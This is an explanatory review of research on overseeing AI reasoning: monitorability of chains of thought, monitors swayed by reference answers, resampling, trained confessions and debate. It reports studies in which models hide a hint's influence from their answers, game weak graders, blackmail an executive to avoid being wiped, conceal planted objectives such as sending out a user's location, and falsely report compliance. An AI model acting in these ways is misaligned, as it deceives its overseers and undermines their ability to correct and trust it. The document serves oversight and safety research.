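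Some of the supposedly impossible programming tasks could be solved. In one, the reference solution was 1,317 characters long and the limit was 96, but a DeepSeek model wrote a valid program in 93. The test counts that program as cheating, which lowers the score of a monitor that correctly finds nothing wrong. In other cases, the model treated an absurd limit as a typo and changed it. When the critics counted only what they considered real, unjustified cheating, the monitor's score on the two program-length tests rose by about 17 percentage points.

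### Reading only the answer

A final answer may omit influences that the reasoning mentions. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. Some hints were attributed to a professor and others to a stolen answer key. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the hinted wrong answer. Young then searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words that referred to the hint.

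| Where the model mentioned the hint | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone reading only the answers would see the hint mentioned in about a third of these responses. When the reasoning mentioned the hint, the answer omitted it 63% of the time. Results varied greatly between models. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 19.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's responses and 94.7% of Step-3.5-Flash's. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned a hint.

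Where models mentioned the hint also depended on its type. When models followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer 59% of the time. When the hint came from a stolen answer key, 63% of responses mentioned it only in the reasoning.

Many of the answers that did not mention the hint were just a letter, such as "C", so a reader could at least see that they came with no explanation. A few models gave more misleading answers. In its reasoning on one medical question, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the evidence favoured a different option from the hinted one. Its answer then supported the hinted option with an explanation that was not in the reasoning, that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer deposits on a catheter. Someone who read only the answer would have seen a plausible medical argument and had no reason to suspect a hint.

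Young's percentages depend on a simple word search, which misses paraphrases and can match words such as "source" or "pattern" that have nothing to do with the hint. These false matches are more likely in reasoning thousands of tokens long than in a one-letter answer. Young also counted every response that matched the hinted wrong answer, without correcting for models that would have made the same mistake without the hint. The 11.8% with no mention may therefore include some of these mistakes and some paraphrases, as well as cases where the hint influenced the model without appearing in its text.

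### Reasoning rebuilt from an answer

An overseer who has only an answer might ask a helper to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured how closely such reconstructions resemble the original text for DeepSeek-R1, whose full reasoning is visible. They used *token F1*, a measure of shared vocabulary that is 100 when two texts contain the same tokens.

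In the more realistic of Zhang and colleagues' setups, text rebuilt from the question, the answer and a summary of the reasoning scored 52.8, compared with 49.0 without the summary. They think summaries improve the coherence and correctness of the steps more than this small difference suggests.

An overlap of about 50 doesn't mean that half the steps are right, because any two solutions to the same vector problem will mention the same vectors and many of the same operations. A reconstruction could share most of its vocabulary with the original and still omit the one sentence in which the model chose to rely on a stolen answer key.

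A rebuilt trace can still be good training data for another model, because it only has to show a sensible route from the question to the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that training on rebuilt traces sometimes worked better than training on the real ones, probably because the real ones contained dead ends and backtracking. An investigator may care most about those parts, since an abandoned plan can reveal what the model was considering. The researchers say they can't tell whether a rebuilt trace is accurate when the model hides its reasoning, but that this doesn't matter for their purpose.

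A model could have reached the catheter answer either by following the hint or by believing the explanation about dilute urine. If the question, answer and summary would be the same in both cases, the helper can't tell from them which one happened, and whatever it writes about the model's motive is unsupported. Schulz's proposed translator has the same weakness.

### Monitors that know the right answer

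A helper that has the full reasoning can still judge it mainly by its conclusion. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, using 237 solutions that three AI models wrote to 79 difficult physics questions. Reviewers found that 130 solutions had correct answers and sound reasoning, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had correct answers but at least one false step.

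Eight monitors looked for errors in solutions under three main conditions. They saw the solution alone, with an unverified reference answer, or with an answer labelled as correct. In the last condition, the prompt warned that a correct final answer doesn't imply sound reasoning. The monitors' average *balanced accuracy*, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, rose from 0.637 with the solution alone to 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the answer labelled as correct.

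Most of this improvement came from checking the final answer. Giving monitors the certified answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning, the share they flagged fell by 8 points (95% interval −20 to +3). A rule that only compared final answers would have scored 0.888 on the whole set, higher than the monitors' average.

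The researchers then told seven of the monitors that the wrong answers in 82 solutions were correct, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The share of these solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor with no reference answer had found the exact first error. The monitors accepted the solution in 2 of these cases when given the true answer and in 98 when given the false one.

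The opposite change led monitors to invent faults. Yeadon and colleagues took 50 sound solutions and told the monitors that a different, wrong answer was correct. The share of solutions they flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitors blamed a specific intermediate step, not just the conclusion. The reasoning was the same, so the supposed errors came from the monitors trying to explain a disagreement that the researchers had created.

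Stronger monitors were also affected. Without a reference answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 each flagged more than 80% of the solutions with wrong answers. When told that those answers were correct, they flagged 27% and 19%, respectively.

Trusting a certified answer can be reasonable, because a solution that reaches a wrong conclusion must contain an error somewhere. But certified answers are sometimes wrong. The researchers closely reviewed 99 questions and judged the reference answer wrong or physically defective in 16 of them.

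The 24 flawed solutions with correct answers are weaker evidence than the swapped answers because only two contained an error that undermined the argument for the answer. In one of them, about how a mute changes the sound of a violin, the model correctly stated that a resonance frequency falls but based its argument on a drop in amplitude, which is a different quantity. In the other 22, the errors were in side remarks, in exploratory work that the model later repaired or abandoned, or in calculations that didn't affect the result, so overlooking them mattered less. The swapped answers avoid this problem because the researchers could compare verdicts on identical text.

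None of the flawed solutions was an attempt at deception, and incident reports differ from physics solutions. Still, an investigator who tells a helper how an episode ended may get a causal story that fits the ending. If the investigator asks for an assessment of the transcript before revealing the outcome, they can at least see how much the outcome changes the helper's account.

### How much reasoning can improve a prediction

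The monitors' mistakes could come from the reasoning text or from how they read it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, separate the two. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output and Y a property of the output, such as whether some code special-cases its tests. The *uplift* δ is how much more accurately the best possible monitor predicts Y from the prompt and reasoning than from the prompt alone. They prove that

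0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the reasoning adds about Y once the prompt is known, measured with natural logarithms. If the reasoning adds no information about the property, no monitor can gain from reading it.

Reasoning can also be informative about the output without being informative about the property. The total splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

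The last term is the information about everything else in the output. A chain of thought might determine a program's variable names and structure but contain no information about whether the program special-cases the tests. Both the first term and the uplift would then be zero.

Even information about the right property may not increase accuracy. The log that lost one in five requests for permission gave 0.21 bits of information about whether the agent had asked, but didn't change the best guess. If reasoning were as informative as that log, the bound would allow an uplift of about 0.53, but the actual uplift could be zero.

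Anwar and colleagues then divide a real monitor's shortfall into an *information gap* and an *elicitation error*. The information gap is the monitor's failure to predict the output from the reasoning, for example because the reasoning is in a private code. The elicitation error is its failure to judge the property even when it knows the output. A monitor that uses the target model to predict the output has no information gap, but it can still misjudge what it predicts. The researchers expect elicitation errors to be the larger problem with current models, because these models are still poor at hiding meaning in innocent-looking text.

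The theory assumes that the property depends only on the output and perhaps the prompt. This assumption holds for whether a program cheats on its tests, but not for why the model wrote the program.

### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Since no helper can recover what the reasoning omits, Anwar and colleagues try to make the target model include more. Their reward measures how much a model's reasoning z affects the probability of its output o. For one prompt x, the model makes 16 attempts with different reasoning texts z₁ to z₁₆. Apart from some rescaling, the reward for an attempt is

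log P(o | z, x) − log [average of P(o | z_k, x) over all 16 attempts].

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.1 on average, the reward is log 8. If the reasoning makes no difference, the reward is log 1, which is zero. The method doesn't need a monitor or labels for good and bad behaviour.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a Qwen model on difficult maths problems, using scoring that wrongly accepted any negative number as correct. A monitor also penalised reasoning that showed signs of cheating. The model learned to write genuine-looking reasoning and then give a negative number. Adding the new reward made this less common. A model gets little of that reward if it gives a negative number regardless of what it has written, because its reasoning then has hardly any effect on its answer.

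Reasoning written in a private code could also earn a high reward, because the target model calculates the probabilities and can read its own code. The reconstruction score of natural language autoencoders has the same problem. In these experiments, however, the reasoning remained almost fully readable. The models also did not exploit another loophole, copying the whole output into the reasoning.

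In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) used a later version of the method to repair reasoning that earlier training had made harder to monitor. One model had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to evade a monitor, and a third had learned from artificial documents to obscure its reasoning. The method improved monitorability in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded.

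Some of this change may be in the models' behaviour, as well as in how well they described it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that two of the repaired models also shifted towards correct or honest outputs. The researchers have not yet tested whether the gains survive further training, transfer to other monitors and forms of misbehaviour, and remain compatible with short reasoning. A developer would have to apply the method before deployment, because it can't add anything to an existing transcript.

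### Accurate monitoring and faithful reasoning

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Faithfulness is different from monitorability. Reasoning that a model makes up after settling on an answer can still predict that answer very well, and a monitor may fail to understand even perfectly faithful reasoning. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons faithfully in French and a monitor that can't read French.

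In the first case study of *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), three open models looked for security vulnerabilities in code. A jury of three OpenAI models, given the code, reasoning, final answer and reference answer, graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the main target model, the jury chose the right grade 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across all three target models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

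In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a claim that null characters, which mark the end of a string, would make a program reserve too little memory. The function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the copy can't overflow the reserved memory. A second human expert with the same material as the jury agreed moderately well with the original human grades, so the material contained evidence that the jury failed to use.

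The study provides weaker evidence that the reasoning was faithful. When Li and colleagues removed a direction associated with identifying vulnerabilities from one model's activations, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. This borderline difference (p = 0.051) suggests that the direction affects the verdict, but doesn't establish that the written reasoning describes the computation.

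In their second study, a monitor correctly identified whether an authority's hint had changed the answer in all 22 cases. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success doesn't show that the reasoning helped. Most of the reasoning texts mentioned the authority, but seven attempts to locate the hint's effect inside the model failed. The researchers conclude only that the monitor's success had not shown the reasoning to be faithful, not that the reasoning was unfaithful.

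The property an overseer needs depends on the question. To find out whether an agent tampered with its tests, the overseer only needs a monitor whose verdicts are accurate on similar cases, and Guan and colleagues argue that this is enough for most practical purposes. But if the agent wrote that it edited a file because the user had asked it to, an accurate detector of unauthorised edits could establish whether the edit broke a rule, while the overseer would still need evidence that the explanation was faithful before accepting it.

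### Summaries of reasoning and transcripts

Many developers release a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. Li and colleagues point out that a summary may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was and may remove hesitation, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor might need. They leave the size of these effects to future work. Guan and colleagues excluded recent Gemini and Claude models from their comparison because those models' public interfaces provided only summaries, so their results show what monitors lose without reasoning but not how much of that a summary preserves.

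Yeadon and colleagues cite one test that did include summaries, by Algaba and colleagues (2026). Readers predicted whether a model's answer was correct, and how much summaries and full reasoning added depended heavily on how capable the reader was and whether it could also see the prompt. A summary that adds little for one monitor may therefore add more for another.

A helper that summarises long agent transcripts may also learn to write reports that score well without being accurate. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models with hidden behaviours. They first tried two simple rewards, one based on how concerning the findings were and the other a pass-or-fail score on targets that all had a hidden behaviour. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established.

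The researchers got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target. They also had to include targets with nothing to find, to keep false alarms low. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms. These scores are for whole investigations, so they don't show how accurately an auditor would summarize a fixed transcript.

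Guan and colleagues' evaluations could measure this more directly, because they work with any kind of signal. Researchers could give one monitor the full transcript and another only a helper's summary, then compare their scores. The result would depend on which behaviours they tested. For example, a test that checked only whether an agent had opened a pull request would not have detected that the helper's write-up in the Hugging Face incident left out the deception.

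## Experiments that gather new evidence instead of filling gaps

If two hidden records produce the same signal, a more capable monitor is no better at telling them apart. A new measurement can separate them if they differ on it. In the example of the edited file, the recipient's own record of a request for permission would be such a measurement.

Overseers of AI models can take measurements that investigators of human conduct can't. They can restart a model from the middle of its reasoning, question it as often as they like, or have two copies of it argue in front of a judge. These experiments produce new data, but not always about the question the overseer wants to answer.

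### Rerunning a model from the middle of its reasoning

A model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and different answers. *Resampling* makes use of this by running the model many times from a chosen point. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used it to measure how much each sentence of a chain of thought affects the final answer. They cut the text just before a sentence S and had the model write the rest 100 times, then did the same with S left in place. From the first set they kept only the runs in which the replacement sentence meant something different from S. The importance of S is

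D_KL[p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept)],

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 if they are identical.

The main results come from 20 solutions to ten hard maths problems, all by one model with 14 billion parameters. Sentences that set out a plan or doubted an earlier step affected the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. But when the researchers interrupted the model and forced it to answer at once, the calculations seemed to matter most. Both results can be right, because a calculation changes the answer the model would give if stopped there, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable.

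*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to study why models blackmail an executive in a test scenario. A model that handles a company's email learns that the executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Models sometimes blackmail him, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A helper summarising such a transcript would probably report that the model acted to preserve itself.

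Macar and colleagues took 20 blackmailing transcripts from each of four models and resampled 100 times at each sentence. Because a model often expresses a removed idea again later, they repeated the removal until the idea stayed out of the text. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, fewer than any other kind of sentence. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. For an outcome with two equally likely results, that would be a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The researchers describe the self-preservation finding as a null result, not as proof that self-preservation plays no part, since the model's internal state may not match its text.

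The results also depend on how the experimenter changes the text. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect, as did sentences borrowed from other models. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the blackmail entirely. Someone who tried only handwritten edits might wrongly conclude that the reasoning has little influence on what the model does.

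Resampling can also detect an influence that the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues found 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's wrong hint made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the hinted answer. For each question, they selected a chain of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, into a prompt with no hint, and ran the model 100 times from each point. The more they pasted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as how often the model wrote "Wait", which it did 30% less often when it had seen a hint. A word search like Young's would miss this influence, and so might a monitor looking for a single false statement.

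### Reruns as an answer key

In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues used resampling to build nine tests for tools that analyse reasoning. Such tests need correct answers that don't depend on luck. If a model picks a random number from 1 to 100 and a tool predicts a low one, a single run can't show whether the tool detected a real tendency to pick low numbers. The researchers therefore ran the model many times from the same point and based the correct answer on the results.

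In one test, the tool reads part of a chain of thought and predicts whether the model is about to stop reasoning. The correct answer is yes if the model stopped 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 of 50 reruns, and no if it continued past 200 tokens in at least 45. The researchers discarded cases in between. Probes on the model's activations reached an AUC above 0.90 even when trained on other kinds of problems. GPT-5.2, which read the text, did worse than chance in that setting because it nearly always predicted that the model would stop. The monitor therefore failed to extract an answer that was available. On six of the nine tests, probes or simple word statistics beat the language-model monitors.

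Reruns give a less certain answer key for questions about influence. In the test for sycophancy, a response counts as sycophantic if it matches the user's opinion on a question where that opinion strongly affects the model. As in Guan and colleagues' intervention tests, some of those answers might have matched even if the user had not stated an opinion. Ivanova and colleagues found that a detector could reach an AUC of 0.83 by measuring only the model's uncertainty, so a tool might pass this test by detecting uncertainty rather than sycophancy.

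### What reruns can establish about a past event

Resampling measures what a model tends to do from a given point, but an incident investigator usually needs to know what it did in one run. Suppose the investigator reruns an agent 100 times from just before it edited the file, and it asks for permission in 60 of those reruns. That 60% is a better prior than the 90% average across past edits, but the investigator still doesn't know whether the agent asked in the original run.

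Reruns come close to answering that question only when nearly all of them agree. If the agent never asks in 100 reruns, the investigator can be 95% confident that the chance of its asking from that point was below about 3%. This holds only if the reruns use the same model, the same preceding text and tools that respond as they did before. If the agent was exchanging messages with many others, as in the Hugging Face incident, the reruns would also need realistic replies from them.

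The compute required is another obstacle. A typical solution in *Thought Anchors* has about 144 sentences, so resampling 100 times at every sentence takes 14,400 runs. Macar and colleagues consider their method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. It is also better suited to questions about tendencies, such as whether a model would blackmail someone in a similar situation, than to reconstructing an incident.

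### Asking the model what it did

When an overseer questions a model about its own work, the answer can draw on everything in the model's context, including reasoning the overseer hasn't seen. It can't draw on anything else about that episode, because the model's weights and the preceding text determine its activations. Questioning can therefore give new evidence to an overseer who has only the final answer, but for one who already has the complete context, it can at most make the existing information easier to use.

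The value of a denial depends on how often the model admits real violations. Let a be that rate, and assume for simplicity that the model never confesses to something it didn't do. If 10% of edits are unauthorised, then

P(unauthorised | denial) = 0.1(1 − a) / (0.1(1 − a) + 0.9).

A denial lowers the probability of a violation from 10% to about 2% if a = 0.8, but leaves it at 10% if a = 0.

The formula also requires the value of a to hold for the violation in question. A log that loses one request in five at random does so whatever the agent was doing. But a self-report comes from the model that may have broken the rule, and whatever led it to break the rule may also lead it to deny doing so. If a model admits 80% of its violations overall but none of the serious ones, its denial is no evidence against a serious one.

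Ordinary reports show this kind of dependence. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents break rules during realistic office work. The six models with the most violations disclosed them in only 1 to 9 of the 19 or 20 reports examined for each model, and one of these models, Gemma 4 26B, falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 cases. The other six models disclosed their violations in most of their reports. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes of cheating by AI agents. In 55% of them, the agent's report at least partly disclosed the conflict with the specification. In 34%, the agent's reasoning recognised the conflict but its report left it out or misrepresented it.

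Self-assessments can also be a poor way to compare models. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) had 12 models audit their own unsupported inferences about users and compared the results with a judge's ratings. The correlation was −0.60, so the judge tended to find more problems in models that reported fewer. But with only 12 models, the confidence interval included zero. Differences in how strictly the models judged themselves may explain the pattern.

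### Training models to confess

Direct questions work badly on a model told to keep a secret. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary task and a hidden objective, such as sending the user's location to an outside address, and told it to conceal the objective. When they later asked the model whether it had a hidden objective, it always denied having one.

They then trained the model on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and truthfully said whether its answer was correct. None of the examples involved hidden objectives, but the trained model admitted to its hidden objective almost every time and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases caught with the share of admissions that are true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of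 the details, depending on the task. The admissions revealed what the model had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. The objective was written in the model's prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that the training would reveal a goal acquired in some other way.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that covers a wider range of misconduct. After its answer, the model writes a *confession* that lists the instructions it should have followed and assesses whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and admitting a violation doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage includes cases with no violation in the total, so if the model had broken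 instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

In one experiment, the model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, which fooled the weak model that was scoring it. The same weak model scored its confessions, yet they became more accurate during this training. In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that telling the truth was easier, because a model can readily point to a shortcut it took and a judge can readily check it. If a lie would fool the judge half the time and an honest confession would convince it more often, honesty earns the higher reward.

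That argument is weaker for misconduct that a judge would hardly ever notice. If the judge would detect subtle tampering 1% of the time but misunderstand an honest account of it 5% of the time, and the penalties were equal, the model would get more reward by leaving the tampering out of its confession. Training could then produce confessions that match what the judge would believe, like the human simulator in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed violations in its tests came from real confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions, rather than attempts to mislead. But the tests counted only violations that the evaluators could recognise. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about and leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. In many of their initial comparisons, monitors did worse with confessions than with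 the chain of thought.

Confessions come after the event and on request. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether four models without such training would report themselves while working. The models could use tools to alert an AI or human monitor, and GPT-5 judged which cases warranted a report. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of those cases. When the researchers tied the models' evaluation to using the tools, reports rose to 147% of the number of warranted cases, so many were unnecessary. The models still never rated their own misbehaviour as highly severe in a report. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, reported one high-severity case of sycophancy but labelled it as low. The models also preferred the monitor that seemed most lenient, choosing an AI or a junior reviewer over a senior one.

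Golchin and Wetter attribute the low rate to unwillingness, since these models are good at using tools. But most of their tests involved hints that might sway an answer, and a model may not recognise that a hint has swayed it. The pasted reasoning in *Thought Branches* showed how gradual that influence can be. Some reports may therefore be missing because the models didn't notice the influence.

### Debate before a judge who sees less

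In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a version in which both debaters have read a long passage and the judge sees only their arguments. In some such experiments, the debaters can quote the passage, and software marks a quotation as verified if it matches the passage word for word.

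Each verified quotation gives the judge a small piece of evidence from the hidden text, chosen by a debater who has read all of it. Suppose one sentence out of 300 settles the question. A judge who read ten sentences at random would have about a 3% chance of seeing it, but a debater can quote it immediately. The software confirms only that the quoted words appear in the text. They might be a character's lie, or describe a situation that changes two pages later, and the judge depends on the other debater to point this out.

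In a set-up called *consultancy*, there is only one debater, who can mislead the judge through the choice of quotations. Experiments often assign this consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the human judges' errors in a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. An opposing debater can supply evidence that the consultant leaves out, but neither can supply evidence they haven't seen.

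A judge may need few measurements to settle a dispute. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how many of a million log entries show access to a forbidden folder. Alice states how many are in each half of the log, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, so Bob picks that half and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single entry, which the judge can read.

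Irving and colleagues proved a much more general result for debaters with unlimited computing power who argue perfectly. With their help, a judge who works in polynomial time (a standard definition of feasible computation) can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that if a circuit can compute the answer, the number of bits of the debate the judge has to inspect grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the circuit's size. These are theorems about idealised debates, and an overseer who applied them to a log would also need the final entry to be genuine. If the agent had faked it, the judge could check it correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

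### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob can win the argument about the log because he can count the entries in each half himself. On harder problems, a dishonest Alice could divide an easy question into claims so difficult that Bob can't tell which one is false, even if he knows one must be. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that it arose in earlier experiments without anyone planning it.

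Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2023, avoids the problem because an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more. However, the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that people could judge, so they lose the efficiency of narrowing the dispute to one small claim.

Prover-estimator debate keeps that efficiency. Alice still divides the question into smaller claims, but Bob only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then has to choose one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, she can't reliably show that any of Bob's estimates is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using computing effort comparable to hers.

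The drawback is that some correct arguments fail. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps, lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% reduces the probability of the conclusion to about 37%. Bob could therefore defeat a correct argument by making many slightly pessimistic estimates. The theorem guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if she can find a *stable* argument, one that doesn't depend on such small differences. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

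### How much debate helps real judges

Results improved over time in experiments where the passage was hidden from the judge. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported gains with language models as debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from the evidence debaters bring to the judge rather than from better reasoning about it.

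Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming and logic problems with no hidden evidence. One model proposed a solution, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judge's average F1 score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models and had no effect for the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs without a benefit, judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. A single critique produced almost all of the gain, so an overseer might not need a full debate.

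The newest large experiment with people also had no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief, to judge claims about unfamiliar technologies. Among those who read a debate and judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

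The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 correct answers out of 92), but flipping a coin would have raised it to about 50%. With only 92 judges, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. Among AI judges without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

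Debate may be more useful during training, when a model has time to learn a judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers scored answers against the correct ones. But in preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a real flaw.

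## Whether helpers say when the evidence is insufficient, and whether people notice

When an overseer can't get new evidence, a helper may have to guess. A guess does little harm if the helper labels it as one. Language models often don't label their guesses, partly because of how developers train and score them, and people often fail to notice.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace guessing to two stages of training. In the first, *pretraining*, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a statement is true. Any language model can act as a judge if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that rarely produced falsehoods would therefore be a good judge. If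 true and false statements are hard to tell apart, the model must produce errors:

error rate ≥ 2 · (judging error) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The judging error is the share of mistakes on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of true and false statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. For birthdays, each correct date has 364 wrong alternatives, so |V|/|E| is also small.

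A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern, so a model can know it only by having seen it. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This share matters because it estimates how often the next fact will be missing from the data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

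These errors aren't inevitable. A model that answered from a fixed list and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would imitate its training text poorly. The theorem concerns general facts, not reports on logs, but by analogy a helper is in an even worse position with an unlogged request for permission, because that request didn't appear in its training data even once.

Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs c points. A guess with probability p of being right earns on average

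p − c(1 − p).

If wrong answers aren't penalized, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and abstaining is better. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit.

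One proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the test's instructions and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t) points, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than t. The penalty is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for 90%.

A moderate penalty for wrong answers would not stop the helper that always answers "the agent asked first". That answer is right 90% of the time, so it averages 0.6 points with a 3-point penalty and zero with a 9-point penalty. An overseer who wants the helper to say when the log doesn't show whether the agent asked has to set the threshold above the base rate, or penalize missed violations much more heavily than other errors.

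### Questions with no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no definite answer. Some rested on a false premise or asked about something nobody knows. Others lacked necessary information, such as a maths problem that the researchers had cut down to its final question. The main measure was how often a model abstained when it should have, by declining to answer or pointing out the problem.

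Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even on maths and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Giving them more room to reason improved their accuracy on answerable questions but generally made abstention worse.

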